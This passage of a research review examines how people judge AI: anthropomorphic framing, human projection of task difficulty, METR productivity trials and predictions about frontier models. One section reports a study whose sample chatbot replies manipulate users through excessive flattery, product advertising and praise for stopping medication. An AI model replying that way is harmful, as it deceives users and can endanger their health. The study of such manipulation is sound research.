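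In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI, as French and Hancock had done for feeds, because metaphors can reveal views that people find hard to state directly. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of the results, Americans generally saw AI as warm and competent, and increasingly so over time. Lin adds that people's metaphors are related to whether they trust and adopt AI. But people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors. Researchers have to assign descriptions at random to find out whether the descriptions change beliefs.

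In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI either watched no video or watched one of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the models possessed each of 40 mental capacities. People who had watched the companion video gave ratings about half a point higher than the others for both cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to these ratings.

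After the companion video, people saw more of a mind in the models but trusted their answers less (4.31) than after the tool video (4.77). Critics who worry that human-like descriptions cause overtrust might have expected the companion video to raise trust.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time and contradicted itself half the time. For example, it might say that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but which video people watched had no significant effect on how often they gave the same answer as Theta. They did so between 74% and 77% of the time in every group.

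The machine video did seem to make people more alert to contradictions. When Theta contradicted itself, 57% of those who had watched the video still gave the same answer as Theta, compared with 62% of all participants. This effect could be useful, but the difference is small and nothing was at stake in the task.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, prepared two versions of each of several published articles about language models or recommendation systems, changing only the wording. In one version, for example, nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, 718 people answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

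The human-like wording made little or no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, whether AI will match human teachers in 10 to 20 years.

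Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. A single reading session can therefore change some opinions, so the null results are probably not due to an experiment that couldn't detect changes. The safety testing result is less certain because the questions about it were different before and after the reading.

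The two experiments are compatible, because Chen and colleagues' companion video contained a claim about what language models are, while Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed only the verbs. People seem to respond more to a text's claims about AI than to whether it uses the word "thinks". However, both studies measured the effect immediately, and years of hearing about AI that "thinks" might have an effect that one session does not. Hou and colleagues also didn't ask participants what AI can do today, so wording could affect beliefs about that without showing up in their results.

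### Help or manipulation

*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 49% of American users of language models said the models were smarter than they were. People who believe this may find it hard to object when a chatbot flatters them or steers them towards a product.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular users aged 18 to 29 about 11 imaginary conversations. Each conversation had a neutral reply and a manipulative one. In one, a user asks which colour of light helps with sleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of lamps to buy. Almost everyone noticed the advertising, but only half noticed excessive flattery.

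The reported rate at which participants recognised the manipulation was 82.9% across all the conversations, but the reported average per person was about 7.5 out of 11, or 68%. Perhaps the higher figure includes people who recognised it after the interviewer explained what to look for.

Participants' plans depended on how they interpreted the reply. Those who saw a sales pitch or a political agenda said they would check other sources or tell the chatbot to stop. Others recognised the manipulation but considered it polite or comforting, and saw little need to act. Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 cases, and in 57 of these (18.4%) they still preferred the manipulative reply.

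Some participants accepted a reply because of what they believed about AI in general. One ruled out bias in a suggestion because they considered it "objective fact", with no room for manipulation. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers would be likely to reason this way. Another, who claimed almost no understanding of AI, would have believed a chatbot that put their intelligence in the top 1% or 2%. Across the group, though, people who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not clearly better at recognising manipulation.

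These intentions concerned imaginary conversations, and seeing two replies side by side probably made the manipulation easier to notice. In one conversation, a user says they have stopped taking their medication, and the manipulative reply praises their courage. A real user would have seen only this praise, but participants also saw a neutral reply that advised the user to talk to a doctor. One participant found the praise heart-warming and felt deceived only after reading the neutral reply.

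## How do people infer what an AI can do from what they have seen it do?

Most people have a vague or mistaken idea of how a chatbot produces its answers, but they can see whether it wrote a good cover letter or got a sum wrong. From a few such results, they have to guess how it will do on tasks they haven't tried. People make similar guesses about each other all the time. An adult who can't work out 7 × 8 probably can't solve a quadratic equation, and a student who can solve one can almost certainly multiply. These guesses are usually right because people learn skills in roughly the same order and tend to find the same tasks hard.

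Tasks that people find easy may be harder for an AI than tasks that people find difficult. In MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), the economist Raphaël Raux gives the example of AI that miscounts the Rs in "strawberry" but can solve some of the world's hardest mathematics problems. Someone who saw only the miscounting would probably underestimate the AI's mathematical ability, and someone who saw only the mathematics would trust it to count letters.

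### One rule, two errors

Suppose a person thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI completes 95% of the tasks people find easy and 60% of the tasks they find hard. A weak one completes 50% and 5%. Before seeing any results, the person expects the AI to complete (95 + 50) / 2 = 72.5% of easy tasks and (60 + 5) / 2 = 32.5% of hard ones.

The AI then fails an easy task. A weak AI does this 50% of the time and a strong one only 5% of the time, so the chance that the AI is strong falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. Expected success on hard tasks falls to 0.09 × 60% + 0.91 × 5%, or about 10%. The same calculation for each possible result gives:

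| What the person sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected success on easy tasks | Expected success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 72.5% | 32.5% |
| It passes an easy task | 66% | 79.5% | 41.0% |
| It passes a hard task | 92% | 91.5% | 55.8% |
| It fails an easy task | 9% | 54.1% | 10.0% |
| It fails a hard task | 30% | 63.3% | 21.3% |

A person changes their mind about an AI most when it passes a hard task or fails an easy one. A strong AI is 12 times as likely as a weak one to pass a hard task, but less than twice as likely to pass an easy one.

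The person's arithmetic is correct, but their estimates will be wrong if the AI actually completes 66% of both easy and hard tasks, a possibility they never considered. After seeing the AI fail one easy task, they would underestimate its success rate on hard tasks by 56 percentage points. After seeing it complete one hard task, they would overestimate its success rate on easy tasks by about 25 points. Two people who each try the AI once can therefore make opposite errors while reasoning in the same way.

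More experience would not fully correct the person's estimates either. After many tasks of both kinds, they would become almost certain that the AI is strong, because its results fit "strong" better than "weak". They would then expect it to complete 95% of easy tasks, which is 29 points too high, and 60% of hard ones, which is 6 points too low. To do better, they would have to drop the assumption that the AI does worse on hard tasks than on easy ones.

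### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of judging AI "human projection". In their model, a person places every AI on a single scale of ability and every task on a single scale of difficulty. The difficulty they think a task has for the AI is:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the person knows what is difficult for the AI. If λ is 1, as in the worked example, they judge this entirely by what is difficult for people.

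To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which the two kinds of difficulty differed. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to adults recruited online, and defined each question's human difficulty as the share who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people. It got about a fifth of them wrong at every level of human difficulty.

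Another 911 people then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average estimate of 80% was almost exactly right, but only because their errors cancelled out. They estimated about 90% for the easiest questions and 65% for the hardest. Their estimates fell by 3.2 points for every 10-point increase in how difficult the questions were for humans, compared with 6.6 points among 222 people who made predictions about a randomly chosen human instead.

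The smaller drop for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly applied human standards to it, or that they thought of it as a very good student. The 10% of participants who were most optimistic about humans lowered their estimates by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, nearly the same amount as people did for ChatGPT.

Participants also saw one of ChatGPT's answers to a different question and then revised an earlier estimate. The results imply that a success on a typical hard question raised estimates about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy question lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people overreact to successes on hard questions than that they overreact to failures on easy ones.

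Dreyfuss and Raux allow that projection may be rational. For someone who knows little about an AI, how hard a task is for humans may be the best available guide to how hard it is for the AI. How far this guide misleads them depends on the task. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found the similarity its title describes in content moderation dilemmas. Time horizons also assume some agreement between human and AI difficulty, since they are useful only if models fail more often on tasks that take skilled people longer.

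ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so its scores are no guide to how well current models perform. The direction of people's errors may have changed too. If a model gets nearly every question in a subject right, people can't overestimate it by much in that subject. People who judge by how hard questions are for humans will then mostly underestimate the model on the hard ones.

### Sixty problems to delegate

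People who keep using an AI choose which tasks to give it, and these choices determine what they learn about it. Dreyfuss and Raux modelled this with a manager who has an easy task and a hard task, and can give each to a worker or an AI. They looked for stable arrangements, in which the manager's choice is best given the manager's beliefs, and those beliefs best fit the results the manager sees.

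If the manager projects fully, using the AI for only one of the tasks is never stable, even when that would be most profitable. When the AI beats the worker on the hard task, the manager concludes that it has more ability and gives it the easy task too. When it does worse, the manager stops using it. Using no AI is always stable, because a pessimistic manager who never tries it sees no evidence that would change their mind. In an extension of the model in which AI gradually improves, such managers adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

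To test part of this, Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to assign each of 60 mathematics problems to a human or an AI. Half were easy (grade school level) and half were hard (high school level). Participants learned immediately whether each answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best strategy was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

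For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. For the other 58, it was simply a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem at the end, compared with 15% in the black box group. Of those who worked with Morgan, 55% chose the best strategy, compared with 73% of those who worked with the black box.

Some people would have overused the AI even without projection. Someone who tried humans and the AI on 15 easy problems each would see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time by luck. Overusing the AI also lost participants only 1.2 correct answers out of ten on average, whereas giving humans the hard problems would have lost them 4.3. But luck can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, because participants in both faced the same odds.

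An earlier sample of 309 people also overused the black box less than Morgan, but they did not choose the best strategy more often with the black box. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they added the grade school and high school labels and reran the experiment. The evidence that a less human-like AI reduces overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions.

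In Hou and colleagues' experiment, human-like verbs in articles about AI barely affected readers' opinions. Dreyfuss and Raux changed much more than the verbs, and their participants may have taken "black box" as a warning to be careful.

### Two kinds of useless answer

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but the first mistake is easier to understand because a person could more easily have made it.

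The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of mistakes that parents rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They then showed 905 current or expectant parents three good answers followed by two of these mistakes. Half the parents saw the more reasonable mistakes and half saw the less reasonable ones.

Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after strange mistakes than after reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey, but those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

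According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the parents read too much into the strange mistakes. The chatbot, Dewey, displays the stored answer that scores highest on its own measure of similarity, which differs from a person's, and most of its answers are very useful. This is plausible, but the experiment involved only one chatbot. If bad chatbots make more strange mistakes than good ones, the parents were right to be more suspicious. But a parent can see at once that advice about baby food doesn't answer a question about car seats, so a strange mistake may do less harm than a plausible one.

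### When a better model gets the wrong jobs

A more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, explain this with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. A user realises that the first can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that, but assumes the second can do all mathematics.

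Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. The first model gets only the arithmetic questions and answers all 100 correctly. The second gets 300 questions and answers 200 correctly, twice as many as the first, but its success rate is only 67%. Which model serves the user better depends on how much harm the 100 wrong answers would do. In homework practice the user might gladly accept them, but in engineering they could be disastrous.

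Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by collecting 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to logic. For each judgement, a participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs likely to change people's minds, so the collection contains more strong inferences than ordinary use would produce.

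They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, people were unlikely to change their estimate for a complex chemistry question after an AI answered a basic question about colour correctly, but more likely to after it answered incorrectly. The worked example shows the same pattern, since failing an easy question matters much more there than getting it right.

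People often made wrong inferences about what Llama-2 70B, an early model from Meta, could do. The model tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle but failed a nearly identical one. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

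Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well people's estimated beliefs matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best (0.569 out of 1) for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, but worst (0.379) for users who require 99% confidence. The researchers concluded that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

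The measurements support this less strongly than the imaginary models suggest. At the 99% threshold, the best score was only 0.392, so the eight models hardly differed. The score at this threshold mostly reflects how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong, and they gave such answers a better than 60% chance of being right whichever model produced them. The score also does not account for how many wrong answers each model gives, so a cautious user might still encounter fewer errors with GPT-4. Nobody in the study chose tasks for GPT-4, because BERT estimated what people would believe. All eight models are now old, and people may be better or worse at predicting newer ones.

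### Expecting an AI to choose as we would

People also project their preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and playing strategic games. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a human user's behalf, with a bonus for close predictions. "Alignment" here means how closely the AI's choices match those people would make for themselves.

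In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also tended towards the participant's own choice, so cautious people expected a more cautious AI. He and colleagues describe the two tendencies with one formula:

expected AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI choice − average human choice)

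People who predicted the AI accurately would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose instead that ρ is 0.4 and r is 0.3, and that out of $100, the average person would put $50 into a risky investment, the AI $80, and a cautious user $20. The user expects the AI to invest 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = $47. They may therefore let it decide and end up with $33 more at risk than they expected.

In He and colleagues' model, improving the AI can leave some people worse off. If its choices move somewhat closer to the average person's, people who already underestimate the remaining gap may start handing over decisions they should have kept. People with unusual tastes can do better than others because they are less likely to expect the AI to share their tastes.

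People projected their own choices onto GPT-4o about as much as onto other humans, but they predicted the humans' choices more accurately. He et al. think the gap between average predictions and actual AI choices may shrink with newer models. They expect people's tendency to predict that an AI will choose what they would choose to last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI.

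### Does using AI correct the error?

He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately. The delegation experiment is more encouraging, because over half of the participants found the best strategy even with Morgan. But they learned immediately whether each answer was right and could compare humans and the AI on similar problems, and people using AI at work seldom have either advantage.

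METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether experienced programmers could tell if AI was saving them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

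The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been small, but even at the low end AI slowed the developers down when they thought it had sped them up.

These developers were experts in their own projects and had plenty of practice during the trial. But they did each task only once, so they could not compare how long it took with and without AI. Each developer did about 15 different tasks and would have needed careful records to notice a 19% slowdown. The trial is evidence about learning from experience but not about projection, because it measured beliefs about time saved rather than about which tasks AI can do.

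One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The trial may therefore have missed some of the work where AI helped most. If developers had all their work in mind when they gave their estimates, this omission could also explain part of the gap between what they believed and what the trial measured.

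This problem became much worse in METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. Some ran several AI agents at once, so they had trouble reporting how long each task took.

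Becker and colleagues think that AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that their own estimates are too low. The refusals show how much developers valued AI by then, but not how much time it saved, since the developers in the first trial had also believed it was helping.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates were that their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both can be true, because AI lets people quickly make things they would not otherwise have made, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. METR could check the public work of two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group.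 They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more accurate or too pessimistic.

Companies also use self-reports like these. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey on AI use gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had everyone work with AI. It randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times over the older model. The speed-up over working without AI could be larger or smaller.

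METR also spent 11 weeks examining AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

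Anyone who still concludes from the 2025 trial that AI slows programmers down is therefore relying on a result about old tools. The participant who had held back tasks warned that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

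## What does research on feeds and screening predict about judgements of frontier AI?

If we add some assumptions, the findings on feeds and hiring software, together with the experiments on human projection, imply six predictions about how people judge frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The researchers who studied feeds and hiring software were not trying to explain those judgements. We inferred the predictions from the research, although Dreyfuss and Raux come close to making the second and third, and Lin the fifth and sixth.

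### 1. People with the least exposure lag furthest behind

DeVito and colleagues found that people build their theories of feeds mainly from what they see on the platform, often with help from friends and the press. If people judge AI the same way, someone who has only used a free chatbot will treat it as a fair sample of what AI can do. People who see and hear the least about the best models should then have the most outdated idea of them.

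This assumes that most people use AI well below its best. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) gives some evidence by comparing how much "thinking" (text a model generates while working out an answer) people use. Among subscribers to the same Plus plan, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median user, and OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as much. But OpenAI profits when people use more. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need. Evans put the share of users who don't pay at 90% or more.

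People may also not know which model they are using. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, although people might expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. The gap between the models people use and the strongest ones available can also narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that the share of free users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

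Researchers could test the prediction by giving randomly chosen people a better model for a few months. The prediction would be wrong if their estimates of what the best models can do became no more accurate than everyone else's. It would also be wrong if the least exposed people overestimated the best models, perhaps because they knew of these models only from advertisements.

### 2. The same person overestimates reliability and underestimates the upper limit

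In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people place an AI on a single scale of ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a bright graduate will expect it to get simple things right nearly every time and to fail at problems most experts can't solve. Both expectations are wrong if the chatbot sometimes gets simple things wrong and solves some of those harder problems.

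The added premise is that AI stays uneven in this way. In a post that Willison quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasted ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbled very simple questions, with OpenAI's best coding model, which could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. He said the gap exists because companies can more easily train models on tasks where a computer can check the result, and because business customers pay more for these skills. But if models became reliable at nearly everything people ask of them, nobody could overestimate their reliability by much.

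Projection can produce either error, but that doesn't mean the same person will make both, and survey averages can't show whether they do. Suppose half the public are enthusiasts who overrate AI's reliability by 30 points and its success on very hard tasks by 10. The other half are sceptics who underrate its reliability by 10 points and its success on very hard tasks by 30. On average, the public overrates reliability by 10 points and underrates success on very hard tasks by 10, which matches the prediction even though nobody makes both errors. To test the prediction, a survey has to compare each person's two answers. The prediction fails if most people either overrate both or underrate both.

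### 3. Beliefs barely move with steady progress and jump after a surprise

All 25 LGBTQ+ users whom DeVito followed noticed changes to visible features, such as a new layout, but three noticed no change in how an algorithm worked. When DeVito asked specifically about algorithmic changes, nearly half of the changes participants listed were actually to features. Springer and Whittaker conclude from earlier research that people think carefully about how a system works mainly when it violates their expectations (*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, 2018).

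For AI, the prediction also requires that most progress is invisible in everyday use. This is plausible for someone who mainly uses AI to write emails. If the old model already wrote good ones, they will notice little when a new model is much better at biology.

Political concern about AI can rise suddenly. VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe one case in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could end humanity. His warning drew 142 million views on X, and by the next afternoon members of both parties in Congress were calling for action. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, had given similar warnings for years. But people were reacting to a warning rather than to something an AI had done, so we can't infer from this case whether they changed their minds about what AI can do.

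A proper test would require surveying the same people repeatedly. The prediction is wrong if each person's estimates rise a little with every new model and no faster after a famous result. Surveying different people each time would not test the prediction, because the average can rise smoothly even if each person's belief jumps at a different time.

### 4. A useful theory survives even when it is wrong

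The people in Kempton's study who thought a thermostat worked like a valve were wrong, but they still kept their houses warm. Similarly, someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could get good recipes from it for years and have no reason to reconsider.

A false theory about AI should survive ordinary use only if its errors do little harm or are hard to notice. Programmers whose code crashes should therefore correct a false theory sooner than people who ask for career advice. The prediction would be wrong if people using AI gave up harmless false theories as quickly as ones that led to serious mistakes.

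Springer and Whittaker's own experiments suggest another limit, which is that a wrong theory may survive only while a program's workings stay hidden. They built the E-meter, a program that rated how positive a user's writing was as they typed. It used scores for 600 words, and its ratings were off by an average of about 16 points out of 100. One version showed only the overall rating, and the other also coloured each word by its score. The colours helped people who had no idea how the program worked, but people who already had a coherent theory fixated on the mistakes the colours revealed and lost confidence in the program.

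### 5. Knowing the mechanism does not by itself produce accurate judgements

Kempton's interviews and Lin's analysis of "just autocomplete" both describe people who are right about a mechanism but draw the wrong conclusions from it.

The prediction depends on how much a description of the mechanism reveals about performance. For the E-meter it reveals nearly everything, because anyone with the word scores can work out the rating. Knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't let people work out whether it can draft a contract. Knowing the mechanism can still help with particular tasks. For example, someone who knows that models process text in tokens, which are often longer than a single letter, has some reason to expect them to have trouble counting letters.

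Researchers could test this by teaching randomly chosen people how language models work, without showing them any results, and then asking them how likely a model is to succeed at specific tasks. The prediction would be wrong if their average absolute error were well below that of people who had taken an unrelated course.

### 6. Officials reason like everyone else when they use the same sources

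Policymakers have folk theories of AI too, according to Lin. If officials learn about AI from the news, conversations and the products on their phones, they will probably make much the same mistakes as other people.

We therefore need to know where officials get their information. VandeHei and Allen report that AI companies work with new models weeks before release, so they are often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can see. Congress's reaction to Coxon's resignation fits the prediction, since politicians responded to the same viral posts as everyone else. However, they may have responded because voters were alarmed, not because their own beliefs had changed.

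The condition about sources could make the prediction impossible to refute, because someone could explain away any difference by assuming the officials had better information. A fair test would first record what officials and the public read, use and hear, then ask both groups the same questions. The prediction fails if officials with ordinary sources are clearly more accurate than the public, but not if only officials with private briefings are.

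### How frontier AI differs from a feed

Facebook users saw what their feed produced every day, even though they could not see how it worked. Most people can't use the strongest AI models at all. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders know these models mainly from security incidents and announced results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

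This makes sudden jumps in belief more likely, because outsiders don't see the progress between announcements. It also strengthens the prediction about officials, since those without special access depend on the same announcements as the public. Its effect on the prediction about exposure is mixed, because everyone outside the companies lags behind, and even heavy users of public products may be far from the frontier. It weakens the prediction that people underestimate the upper limit, because companies tend to publicise successes, and a success on a hard problem raises people's estimates the most.

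An unreleased model is more like a screening system than a feed because people seldom see its output. Job applicants seldom saw what screening software produced, so they relied on general beliefs and hearsay. Similarly, a few widely repeated claims could determine what people believe about unreleased models.

Another difference is that people mostly use theories of feeds to explain why something happened to them. The definition DeVito uses is about explaining "outcomes, effects, or consequences". To judge capability, people have to consider what a system could do, including on tasks they have never given it. This difference most weakens the prediction about exposure, because people in the feed studies were explaining where their own posts went and might use other evidence to judge what AI could do. It hardly affects the prediction about reliability and the upper limit, because that prediction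 rests on experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux and by Vafa and colleagues in which participants directly estimated an AI's chance of success.

The difference also makes wrong beliefs more likely to last, whether or not they are useful, since someone who never gives an AI a hard problem won't discover that it could have solved it. It slightly strengthens the prediction about mechanisms too, because a mechanism can explain a past result without being enough to predict what will happen on a new task. But some people may have no theory that implies anything about what AI can or can't do. At the lowest of DeVito's four levels of complexity, people knew that an algorithm was doing something but not what, and one thought of it as "internet magic".

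Finally, platforms often change their feeds quietly, while AI companies publicise new models. This weakens the predictions that beliefs barely change and that wrong theories survive, because even people who never use AI hear that it has improved. But a news report about Twitter's timeline set off the protest that DeVito and colleagues studied, and AI products can also change without users knowing. Willison (2025) quotes Altman's explanation that the software choosing which model answered each question had broken for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Anyone who first tried GPT-5 that day could have formed a low opinion of it based partly on other models' answers.

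### Explanations that need no folk theory

People might misjudge AI because they are bad at forecasting, even if they have no idea how AI works. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people expect linear change when AI is improving exponentially. It uses an estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3 times a year. At that rate, if AI can complete one-hour tasks today, it could complete 18-minute tasks a year ago. Someone who expects the same 42-minute gain next year will predict tasks of 1 hour 42 minutes, but if the trend continues, AI will complete tasks of about 3 hours 17 minutes.

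Experts also misjudge AI capability. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and AI experts underestimated it even more. This is consistent with the prediction that knowing how a system works isn't enough to judge its capability accurately, but ordinary forecasting error could explain it equally well.

Straight-line forecasting could also explain why someone who last tried AI a year ago underestimates it today. But it can't explain why the same person would trust its everyday answers too much, or why people in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment misjudged which questions ChatGPT could answer.

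Motivated reasoning is another possibility. A translator may want to believe that AI translates badly, and an investor may want to believe the opposite. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses such motives, including money and reputation, in connection with the belief that chatbots are conscious. It adds that people usually hold on to a conclusion they want only if they can justify it to themselves. If the same is true of beliefs about capability, folk theories may provide the justification, as when a translator dismisses AI because "it's just autocomplete".

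*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found that people's ratings of the logic in a text depended mainly on their opinions about whether AI can reason, while neutral participants could generally identify the strengths and weaknesses of both AI and human reasoning. This need not be motivated reasoning, since a person can interpret a text in line with an existing belief without wanting the belief to be true. Motives are also a poor explanation for the projection experiments, because Dreyfuss and Raux, and He and colleagues, paid participants extra for accurate predictions, and few people can have had a stake in whether ChatGPT can solve easy mathematics problems.

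The predictions about exposure and about officials could both be true even if folk theories had no effect, because people with poor information make mistakes however they reason. Folk theories matter in their own right only if people with the same information and interests make different errors because they explain AI differently. For example, people who think a chatbot looks up its answers should trust its references more than people who think it only strings likely words together. Researchers could test this by teaching each explanation to randomly chosen people and asking them to estimate how often the chatbot's references are correct. If the two groups gave the same estimates, that would suggest people's theories of AI have little to do with how they judge its capability.

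## Does the public overestimate or underestimate frontier AI?

The public both overestimates and underestimates frontier AI. In 2026, Americans largely agreed with people who build AI about what it could already do, but expected far slower progress. In the forecasts we can already check, the public mostly underestimated how fast AI would advance. But when people use chatbots, they often accept wrong answers.

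### Fear and dislike

Many polls about AI measure how people feel about it, which is a poor guide to what they think it can do. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50% and 10%. Some concerned people may think AI works badly and others that it works too well, so we can't infer from their concern whether they overestimate it.

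More specific fears are better evidence of how capable people think AI is. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI and 56% feared cognitive dependency. Both fears make most sense if AI is good enough for employers and users to rely on. According to oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, 75% of the respondents rated AI as good as or better than humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own work. If everyone answered both questions, roughly a fifth or more gave both answers.

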